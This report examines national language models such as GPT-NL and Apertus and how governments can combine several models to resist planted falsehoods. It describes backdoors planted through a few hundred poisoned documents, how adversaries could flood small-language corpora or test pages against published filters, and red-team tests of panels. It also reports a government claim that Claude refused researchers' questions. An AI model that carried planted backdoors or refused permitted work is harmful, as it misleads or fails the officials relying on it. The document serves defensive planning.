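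A national model can be trained on text from sources that outsiders cannot easily add to. An adversary can put up a website overnight, but would struggle to insert an invented referendum into old court rulings, parliamentary records or newspaper archives. Other models may also know little of this material. NARRATE, a research project that tested open models, found that their training had covered cultural texts well but not Belgian government and statistical data. Having a European developer did not help. Models from the French company Mistral did little better than guessing on Dutch and Belgian knowledge, while Chinese and American models scored highest.

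The government also controls post-training, so it can employ its own people to write demonstrations and rate answers instead of using vendors that serve several commercial developers. A model on the ministry's own computers can also read secret reports that staff may not send to a foreign company. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that TNO, a Dutch research organisation, is testing the national model GPT-NL on its own classified projects for this reason. If the army's reports contradict the planted pages about the village, such a model might be the only one on the panel to have read those reports.

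Governments also have other motives for building national models. South Korea's vice science minister cited export controls and national security, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. A national model can guarantee access to AI but still add little to a panel of models, because it may make the same mistakes as foreign ones.

### What a national model takes from abroad

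National models contain very different amounts of foreign work:

- *From scratch on curated or licensed text.* The model starts with random parameters and learns from collections that its developers selected individually. GPT-NL is an example.
- *From scratch on filtered web crawls.* The parameters also start out random, but most of the text comes from the public web, as with the Swiss model Apertus.
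- *Adapted from a foreign model.* The developers take a model that someone else has published and continue training it on text in their own language. This is the cheapest route, but the result keeps much of what the original learned. That may include a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened one only slowly and unevenly.

South Korea's programme shows how hard it can be to classify a model as national. The science ministry started with five teams and planned to eliminate one in January 2026, but a dispute broke out first over what counted as homegrown. Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud had used open-source technology from the Chinese company Alibaba. Critics also claimed that the startup Upstage's model resembled one from China's Zhipu AI, and that SK Telecom's configuration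 was similar to DeepSeek's. The ministry eliminated two teams instead of one, Naver Cloud and NC AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

When a panel includes a national model, it matters whether the model's developers borrowed trained parameters or only a configuration. Trained parameters can carry facts, slants and backdoors. A configuration specifies things like the number of layers in the network and contains no text, so it can't pass on a planted falsehood. A shared configuration may still make models fail on the same questions, since Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture made more similar errors. GPT-NL also has a borrowed design, but de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) state in *System Architecture Document* that its training began from random parameters.

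The Korean programme does not choose its winners for their independence. Motif Technologies, a startup that joined after the first round, developed its own architecture, tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and training software. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance, the highest score outside the United States and China. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry still eliminated Motif in August 2026 because it rated the model lower for usability. *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026) reports that the government will choose two of the three remaining teams early in 2027.

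Of the models still in the programme, SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*, and the first version of LG's K-EXAONE had 236 billion. LG reviewed all its training data, according to The Korea Herald's *LG's K-Exaone breaks into global top 10 AI rankings*, but it was looking for copyright problems, not planted falsehoods. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that models like these, which anyone can download, usually come without details of their training data. A buyer therefore can't tell how much of it came from the same web crawls that foreign developers use.

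Korean models may also come to depend on each other. SK Telecom intends A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X K2, to act as a teacher for models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*. Several Korean companies could then sell models that had learned the same mistakes from A.X K1.

### Who can write to the Dutch corpus

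The Netherlands Forensic Institute, TNO and SURF, an IT cooperative for education and research, are building GPT-NL with €13.5 million of public money. The model has 26 billion parameters, and its pretraining finished in December 2025. Five organisations began trials in early 2026, and the developers plan a wider release in the second half of the year.

The developers train only on text they have permission to use. This rules out most of the open web, and also Wikipedia, whose licence might have required them to release the model on the same terms. The table groups the Dutch text by source, using figures from *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026). The last column is an assessment of how an adversary might get text into each source.

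| Source | Dutch tokens (billions) | An outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Councils, ministries, parliament, courts and EU bodies | 23.9 | Slow, perhaps a letter or report that ends up in the record |
| Licensed news and other partners' text | about 25 | Getting a false story past editors |
| Old books and archives | 4.1 | Altering the digital copy of a century-old document |
| YouTube transcripts, translated by machine | 6.2 | Uploading a video under an open licence |
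| Wikidata, a database of facts, turned into sentences | 1.3 | Editing an entry |
| Ordinary web pages | 0.04 | Running a large site that passes a manual licence check |

More than 85% of the Dutch text comes from the first three sources, which are much harder for outsiders to add text to than the web. The news includes articles from over 30 national and regional titles, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). But about 12% of the Dutch text comes from YouTube and Wikidata, where almost anyone can contribute. The developers excluded Wikipedia for legal reasons, not because strangers can edit it, so the rule did not exclude Wikidata.

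Dutch makes up only about a ninth of the whole collection, before adjusting for how often the developers repeat each part. The public part of the corpus also contains 207 billion tokens of English, mostly old books, newspapers and open scientific papers, and 232 billion tokens of code from GitHub. Other developers may well have trained on the same code and papers.

People inspect samples from each collection, especially text that barely passed the automatic filters. They also assess each collection's risks, and the developers generally repeat the riskier collections less often in training. An inspector might notice five hundred similar articles from an unknown institute, but inspectors look for harmful language, personal information and poor quality, so they may miss a calm, well-written falsehood.

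In their slides (GPT-NL, 2026), the developers tell customers that they are certain to be protected against "sleeper agents", meaning hidden backdoors. Starting from random parameters does rule out a backdoor inherited from a foreign model, but not one planted in the training text. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant one. The developers also used Microsoft's Phi-4 model to reword the Wikidata sentences.

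GPT-NL's post-training is less purely Dutch than it might appear. The developers had people write about 10,000 examples, with one person writing each instruction and another the answer. These come to about three million tokens, but the slides give a total of about 170 million for this stage, so most of the text must have come from elsewhere. A ministry that wants GPT-NL for its independence should ask where the rest of the text came from.

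### Apertus and its foreign teachers

In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus for anyone to download, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the tokens are not English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The main English collections are overlapping selections from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the multilingual text also comes mostly from web crawls. The final training stage includes Wikipedia. Pages that reached commercial models through Common Crawl could therefore have reached Apertus too.

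Apertus differs from most commercial models in ways that help a panel. Its web text ends in 2024, so it can't have learned from a site that appeared later. The developers published the scripts that rebuild its training data, so the minister's staff could search that data for the fake institute's pages. An adversary could use the same scripts to test pages against the filters before the next version. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also removed sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even from copies made before the block. This cut about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages, but it wouldn't remove propaganda from sites that allow crawlers.

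Foreign models had a large part in the post-training. Three Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta wrote many of the answers that Apertus learned to imitate or avoid. For about 380,000 ordinary prompts, a reward model built on Llama scored the answers. For about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects, Qwen3-32B was the judge. It received the *Swiss AI Charter*, a list of principles that the developers wrote, together with a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The score was an average weighted by the probability that Qwen gave to each rating:

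score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs, and further training made Apertus more likely to write answers that were rated highly. This meant that a Chinese model decided which answers followed the Swiss principles. If Qwen had a slant on the disputed region, Apertus could have acquired some of it through the ratings. A ministry that put Apertus and a Qwen model on the same panel should therefore not treat them as fully independent on political questions.

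### How much openly licensed text exists

Common Corpus and the Common Pile are large collections of text that any country can use to train a model without crawling the whole web. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gathered about two trillion tokens of out-of-copyright or openly licensed text for *Common Corpus* and trained two small models on it, which performed about as well as others of their size. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates and code. Their two models, each with 7 billion parameters, matched Meta's 2023 Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size.

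Open text is therefore enough to train a useful small model, at least in English. It's much scarcer in other languages. Van Oort and colleagues found only about 8 billion Dutch tokens in Common Corpus, mostly from texts about 140 years old. A model trained on those would answer questions about the nineteenth century better than questions about current events.

Restricting the data to official sources also makes models weaker. In a controlled test, Kandpal and colleagues compared their collection, the Common Pile, with three others, including KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents. The Common Pile produced much better models than any of the others. KL3M is the hardest of the four to insert text into, so a ministry that wanted that protection from manipulation would have to accept some loss of quality.

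An open licence is not evidence that a text is true. The fake institute could put a Creative Commons licence on every page, and would have an incentive to do so. Kandpal and colleagues kept web pages that carried such a licence and manually checked the thousand largest sites only to confirm the licence. They also included wikis and online forums. The collection's main advantage for a panel may be that it excludes text written by language models, so a model trained on it is less likely to pick up another model's tendencies.

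### Weaker models and useful disagreement

A sovereign model is usually weaker than the best commercial ones, so it adds mistakes as well as independence. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes results that Edwin Rijgersberg, a former GPT-NL project leader, compiled from TNO's own tests. GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing on a Dutch test of factual knowledge, and it scored below the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus on all four tests compared. The curated corpus may not be the only reason, because GPT-NL was tested before its post-training and the two models differ in more than their data. South Korea is closer to the leaders, but OhmyNews reports that its best model still trailed the top model by 16 points on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, down from 19 in the previous round.

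A weak model can still be useful. Suppose the minister has two commercial models and must choose a third, either another commercial model or the sovereign one. Each commercial model accepts 20% of planted reports, any two both accept 12%, and all three accept 9%. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 5% of the time, any two are both wrong 3% of the time, and all three are wrong 2% of the time. The sovereign model is much worse, accepting 40% of planted reports and getting 25% of ordinary questions wrong, but its failures are independent of the others'.

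| | Third commercial model | Sovereign model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority accepts a planted report | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| All three accept a planted report | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Majority is wrong on an ordinary question | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Models disagree on an ordinary question | 6.0% | 29.5% |

In this invented example, adding the sovereign model almost halves the number of planted reports that deceive the whole panel, but hardly changes how often they deceive the majority. It also makes the panel disagree on nearly a third of ordinary questions, so when tampering is rare, almost all disagreements would be false alarms. The ministry could reduce these by using the sovereign model only for subjects it handles well, such as domestic law and regional history.

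A sovereign model can prevent silent failures by rejecting falsehoods that the other two models have accepted, and this matters more here than its overall accuracy. In the example, a third commercial model would accept nine of every twelve such falsehoods. A sovereign model that accepted fewer would be the better choice, even if it did poorly on other questions.

Benchmark scores count a sovereign model's errors but don't measure whether other models make the same ones. Even if few errors overlapped, the national data might not be the reason. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar errors, and Hossain and colleagues found that small open models shared few errors with leading ones, so GPT-NL's errors might differ from a commercial model's simply because GPT-NL is weaker. To check, researchers could compare GPT-NL with an equally accurate foreign model on the same questions.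 If both shared equally few errors with the commercial models, the ministry could get the same benefit by downloading the foreign model for free. The test should also include planted falsehoods, since a model that knows few facts may be easy to persuade.

South Korea's government wants the country's models to catch up with the leading ones. But more accurate models tend to share more errors, so if the Korean models do catch up, they may make more of the same mistakes as the leading models.

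### Small languages

An adversary may find it easier to flood the training data of a small language. Van Oort and colleagues searched seven Common Crawl snapshots for pages with Creative Commons licences and found 87.5 billion tokens in English, 2.8 billion in Dutch and 0.2 billion in Frisian. If a campaign added 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, they would make up 0.01% of the English text, 0.4% of the Dutch and 5% of the Frisian. The Pravda network, which publishes millions of articles a year in dozens of languages, could produce far more.

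Filters may be weaker in small languages too. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered for quality only in the 20 languages with the most text, and for toxic content only in nine. For the rest, they used the existing multilingual collection without these extra checks because they did not want to lose more of the little text available.

A shortage of text in a language probably makes it easier to plant false beliefs, because fewer accurate pages contradict them, but it may make little difference to backdoors. A country whose language has few speakers therefore has the most to gain from a closed corpus of archives and licensed news, but it also has less such text to collect. It can add text in other languages, as the Dutch developers did with German and Danish, though every addition from an open source gives outsiders another opportunity to insert manipulated text.

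### When the home government shapes the answers

A government that can keep foreign propaganda out of a model can also put its own in, for example by choosing which newspapers to license, which archives to digitise and which principles to reward. Public bodies produced about two thirds of the Dutch text in GPT-NL's public corpus. Council and parliamentary records are not state propaganda, because they include the opposition's speeches. But in a country without a free opposition, a similar collection would contain mostly the government's view. Waight and colleagues found that training a model on state-scripted news made it more favourable to that state.

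Post-training offers more direct control. The developers of Apertus asked 163 Swiss residents about the eleven principles in their charter, and an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each. But the principles are general, such as using verified facts and preventing harm, and most people in any country would support them. Political influence is more likely to enter when someone decides how the principles apply to a particular question. Even deciding which questions are controversial is difficult. When volunteers labelled 800 examples, they all agreed on only 52%, and Qwen's labels were correct 73% of the time.

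A government can also influence developers through money and equipment. South Korea's ministry scores the teams, keeps their individual rankings secret and gives those that advance access to about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips. There is no evidence that the ministry has used this power to change models' political answers, but a developer that needs the chips would have a reason not to embarrass it.

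The minister's own side could mislead her without meaning to. If the army wrongly reports that it still holds the village, and the sovereign model treats official reports as reliable, the model's answer will seem to confirm the army's report even though it is based on that report. If the ministry's archives contain its old mistakes, the model could also learn and repeat them.

Publishing the data and training scripts, as the Swiss developers did, lets outsiders look for such problems. The Dutch developers will release only a description of the licensed news and will provide the model on request. Foreign models on the panel are a further check, since their developers have less reason to protect the minister's government. She would lose this check if she replaced all the foreign models with sovereign ones.

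### When a sovereign model searches the web

Curated training data does not help with news published after training, which the model has to look up. If it uses the same search engine as the commercial models, it may receive the same planted pages, and a model with little knowledge of its own may be more likely to rely on them. GPT-NL is likely to face this problem because its developers designed it mainly to work with supplied documents. Its basic version can read only about 3,000 words at a time, though they have planned for longer inputs. A few planted pages could leave no room for accurate ones.

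A domestic search engine would help only partly. Upstage has connected its model to the Korean portal Daum, and a national portal may rank pages differently from Google or Bing. But the portal still has to collect pages from the open web, and in a data void it may find only the planted ones. Switching off search would keep those pages out, but the model would then be useless for questions about recent events.

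A better arrangement is to let the sovereign model search a closed collection of recent reports from the national news agency, regional newspapers, the army and the district administration, while the commercial models search the web. If the commercial models find reports that the village has fallen and the sovereign model finds none, the minister's staff have a specific reason to call the district. But they should not assume that the sovereign model is right, because domestic reporters may not have reached the village, and wartime censorship can keep a defeat out of every source in the collection.

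## Choosing and running a panel in government

A ministry without a model of its own can still choose which commercial models to consult, test them on known falsehoods, and set rules for acting on their answers. Some governments already use several models, though mostly for reasons other than resisting manipulation.

### What governments do now

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often asked AI tools for a "second opinion". *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes him asking what others had done and whether to "think the complete opposite". He used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, according to PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. His stated reason was to test his own thinking, not to check one chatbot against the other. His spokesperson said he entered no sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't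 vote for ChatGPT*. That restriction also limits what the chatbots could advise him on.

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, buys models on a far larger scale. In July 2025 its AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained the contract papers through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would, among other things, "enhance military decision making".

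Four contracts did not give the War Department a panel on its classified network, because Anthropic's Claude remained the only model there until the spring of 2026, as Valinsky (2026) reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. By then the department had broken with Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In May the department announced agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks, though Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies were still settling the details. Some of the eight, such as Oracle, are better known for cloud computing than for training models, so the group may not supply eight separately trained models.

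ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, in August 2026. The aim was to let staff use each model's strengths, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading model changes every month or even every week. He also praised Grok for its speed (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but an analyst who picks the fastest model for a job still gets only one answer.

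In these announcements and interviews, officials justified buying several models by citing capability, flexibility and the need to avoid depending on one vendor. They did not mention poisoned data or planted reports. The government did, however, cite manipulation as a reason to exclude a supplier. In September a federal appeals court accepted its finding that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic, because the company trained the model and could in theory update it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the ruling, warns that this reasoning could apply to many other contractors. Almost any commercial developer trains and updates its own models, so the court's reasoning supports comparing several suppliers at least as well as it supports removing one.

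*Trustchain* (Baugh, Parson and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from a US defence contractor, comes closer to a panel. It combines four small models that run on local computers. The researchers present the system as a defence against poisoning, but they chose models with similar architectures so that a program could compare the models' internal states. Kim and colleagues found that such models make more similar errors. In the *Trustchain* experiment, the false answers came from models prompted to give them, not from poisoned models.

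### Which models to choose

If models made independent errors, the ministry should simply buy the most accurate ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for yes-or-no questions and then work out what changes when errors overlap. They use mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When a model *j* joins a set of models *S*, the panel gains

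gain = *I*(truth; answer of *j*) − *I*(answer of *j*; answers of *S*) + *I*(error of *j*; errors of *S*)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises a model for repeating the other models' answers. The third term, surprisingly, rewards overlapping errors. An exact copy of a model already on the panel shows why this term is needed. If the model is right 80% of the time, the gain in bits is 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0, as it should be, because a copy neither helps nor harms the panel. Without the third term, the score would be −0.72, and the ministry would reject strong models merely for agreeing with other strong models. The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to err whether the right answer is yes or no.

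The selection method starts with the most informative single model, then repeatedly adds the model that brings the largest gain. Turkmen and colleagues tried it with twelve models on 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions, using 80% of the questions to choose the models and the rest to test them. The table shows the results for panels of five and lists the models picked in one of the runs.

| How the panel was chosen | Models | Error rate |
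|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.3% |
| Highest accuracy | Mostly OpenAI models | 17.0% |
| Accuracy minus repetition, without the third term | GPT-5-chat, Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1-nano, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 17.3% |

Accuracy therefore matters as well as low error overlap when choosing models. The panel in the last row was diverse, but three of its five members were right only 66–71% of the time. The best panel combined models from different developers, and most of its members were strong. Even so, it improved only slightly on GPT-5-chat alone, which was wrong about 17% of the time.

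Turkmen and colleagues also give an example in which a weaker panel beats a stronger one. On a question about how nerve cells transport material, three of four models from different developers answered correctly, although their average accuracy was only 72%. A panel averaging 81% got it wrong because most of its GPT models made the same mistake. This is one question chosen as an illustration, and the table shows that weak but varied panels do not generally do better.

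To calculate the lowest error rate that a growing panel of correlated models can reach, Turkmen and colleagues suppose that each model has a score for each question:

*Z* = √*ρ* × *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ξ*

*U* is a shared component, such as the difficulty of the question, and *ξ* is the model's own. Both follow a standard bell curve. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold *τ*, set to match its error rate *ε*. In a very large panel the individual components average out, so the majority errs whenever √*ρ* × *U* is below *τ*. The error rate therefore cannot fall below

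floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*ε*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The average *ρ* on the medical questions was 0.55. If the minister's models are each wrong 20% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, and dividing by √0.55 gives −1.13, which puts the floor at 12.8%. Halving *ρ* would lower it to 5.4%. The *ρ* in this formula is not the phi coefficient from earlier sections. At this error rate, a *ρ* of 0.55 corresponds to a phi of about 0.33.

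Large panels can do worse than small ones. Turkmen and colleagues combine models' answers by looking up how often each pattern of answers has meant yes in the past, rather than by counting votes. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, but for one set of general knowledge questions they had only 8,000 past questions to learn from. The error rate was 14.1% with six models and about 17.1% with all thirteen. Three models produce only eight patterns, so a ministry could estimate how often each one means yes from a few hundred checked answers.

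All these results concern accidental errors. To choose a panel that resists deception, the ministry needs the same kind of record for planted falsehoods.

### Measuring the joint fooling rate

The staff could begin with a few hundred claims they know to be false, including the invented events from hostile sites mentioned earlier. They can also make up claims and insert supporting pages into a private copy of the search results, to avoid putting new falsehoods on the web. They should include some true claims too, because a model that rejected everything would never be fooled but would be useless as an advisor.

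The staff then put each claim to each model in a separate session, using the same search tools as the minister's office, and record whether the model accepts, flags or rejects it. A joint failure is a false claim that every model accepts. The staff must decide beforehand whether a model that repeats a claim with a caveat has accepted it.

Finding no joint failures does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

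*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

With 300 tests, the limit is 0.99%, so about one planted falsehood in a hundred might still deceive the whole panel. With 30 tests, the limit is 9.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

Even a good panel will usually have some joint failures in testing, where every model accepts the same planted claim. If three fully independent models each accept 20% of planted claims, all three will accept 0.8% of them, and the panel has only a 9% chance of getting through 300 tests without a joint failure. A ministry that insisted on zero failures would reject most such panels. It should instead report an upper limit on the joint failure rate. For example, three joint failures in 300 tests give an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

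The tests also have to be independent. Ten wordings of each of 30 claims make 300 questions, but a model that accepts one wording of a claim will often accept the rest, so the 300 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 would.

Using the same test to choose the panel introduces another error. Ten candidate models can form 120 panels of three. If every panel had a true joint fooling rate of 1%, about six of them would still show no joint failures in 300 tests by luck. The ministry would probably pick one of those six and wrongly believe it was better than the others. It should test its chosen panel again on new claims.

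The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. An adversary will not choose claims at random from the ministry's list, and Hu and colleagues' carefully arranged posts deceived models far more often than their crude ones. The ministry could also give a few skilled people access to the same models and a week to write pages that fool all three. The number of hours they needed would show more directly how hard the panel is to attack. The ministry would need to repeat both tests whenever a developer releases a new model or changes its search supplier.

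### Rules for acting on the answers

The ministry must also decide what to do when its models disagree. In the invented example from the section on national models, the three commercial models unanimously accept 9% of planted reports and disagree on another 24%. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, they are unanimously wrong 2% of the time and disagree 6% of the time. Suppose a telephone call settles a disagreement correctly 95% of the time.

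| Rule | Planted reports believed | Ordinary questions answered wrongly | Ordinary questions held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 18% | 5% | None |
| Answer only if all agree | 9% | 2% | 6%, with no answer |
| Send any disagreement to a person | 10.2% | 2.3% | 6%, until someone has called |

Following the majority causes no delay but lets through the most planted reports. Requiring unanimity halves that number but leaves the minister without an answer in 6% of ordinary cases and 24% of attacks, which would suit an adversary who only wants her to hesitate. The third rule gives almost the same protection and still produces an answer, as long as someone is free to call the district and can reach it. None of the rules stops the 9% of planted reports that all three models accept.

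At 200 questions a day, staff following the third rule make about twelve calls a day. If one question in a thousand involves tampering, the calls prevent roughly one deception every 64 days that would have succeeded if staff had followed the majority. In those 64 days, staff make about 770 calls and also correct about 350 ordinary mistakes.

A panel can use different rules for different tasks. A majority is enough for a morning news summary, where someone can correct an error the next day. For anything that could lead to a withdrawal, a person should look into every disagreement.

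### Why the minister should see the dissent

A merged answer hides whether the models' vote was unanimous or split. On ordinary questions in this example, a unanimous answer is wrong about 2% of the time. When the vote splits two to one, the majority is wrong half the time, because exactly two models are wrong as often as exactly one is. A minister who reads only "the village has fallen" cannot tell whether the evidence is strong or no better than a coin toss.

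It also matters which model dissents and why. If the only model that searched local newspapers found no sign of an attack, its answer may deserve more weight than the other two models' answers combined. The system that Baugh and colleagues propose returns a single response once its models reach a consensus, so a minister who used it might never learn of a well-founded objection.

One line above the merged answer could be enough for a decision-maker, in place of three full briefings. It might read, "Two models report the village captured, both citing the enemy's defence ministry; the third found no evidence." She may pick whichever answer suits the decision she already prefers. Her staff can reduce this risk by recording what evidence would settle the question before she sees the answers.

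### What a panel costs

A ministry that asks three existing models a few hundred questions a day may well spend more on the staff who investigate disagreements than on licences. The four American contracts from 2025, whose ceilings add up to $800 million, are a poor guide to its costs because they were for building prototypes for all the armed forces.

Security clearance takes longer to arrange. The Indian Express' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* reports that suppliers used to wait 18 months or more for access to secret and top-secret networks, and that newer entrants say it now takes less than three months. ChatGPT needed months of security testing even for unclassified work, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). GenAI.mil opened with Gemini in December 2025 and had no other developer's model for almost nine months.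 A ministry may therefore have three models for public information but only one for secret documents, where it most needs to compare models.

Each supplier that receives the minister's questions gives intruders another place to steal them. If each has a 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes the questions, and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one such breach among three suppliers is 5.9% a year. An adversary must fool several models to mislead the panel, but needs to breach only one supplier to read the questions. Stolen questions would also make it easier to rehearse an attack. Running the models on the ministry's own computers avoids the risk of supplier breaches, but the ministry must then maintain the models itself.

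Finally, a ministry can lose a supplier. The US Department of War excluded Anthropic in March 2026. A California court ruled against one of the two legal grounds in August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the other on 25 September (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The government argued in part that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and might refuse again during an operation. On 18 November it asked the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

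Replacing the model took months. Michael told Vincent in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that users liked them. Staff and contractors had earlier told Reuters that they considered Claude superior and were reluctant to give it up. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had an adequate replacement. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider its ruling and warned that it could cut the government off from advanced AI, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

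A panel limits the damage from such a loss, since the other models keep working if one developer withdraws, goes bankrupt or falls out with the government. But a smaller panel is weaker. If the minister's panel in the example shrank from three models to two, the share of planted reports that deceived every model would rise from 9% to 12%, and there would be no majority to follow when the two disagreed. If clearing a replacement takes three to 18 months, the ministry should have a fourth model cleared and tested before it needs one.
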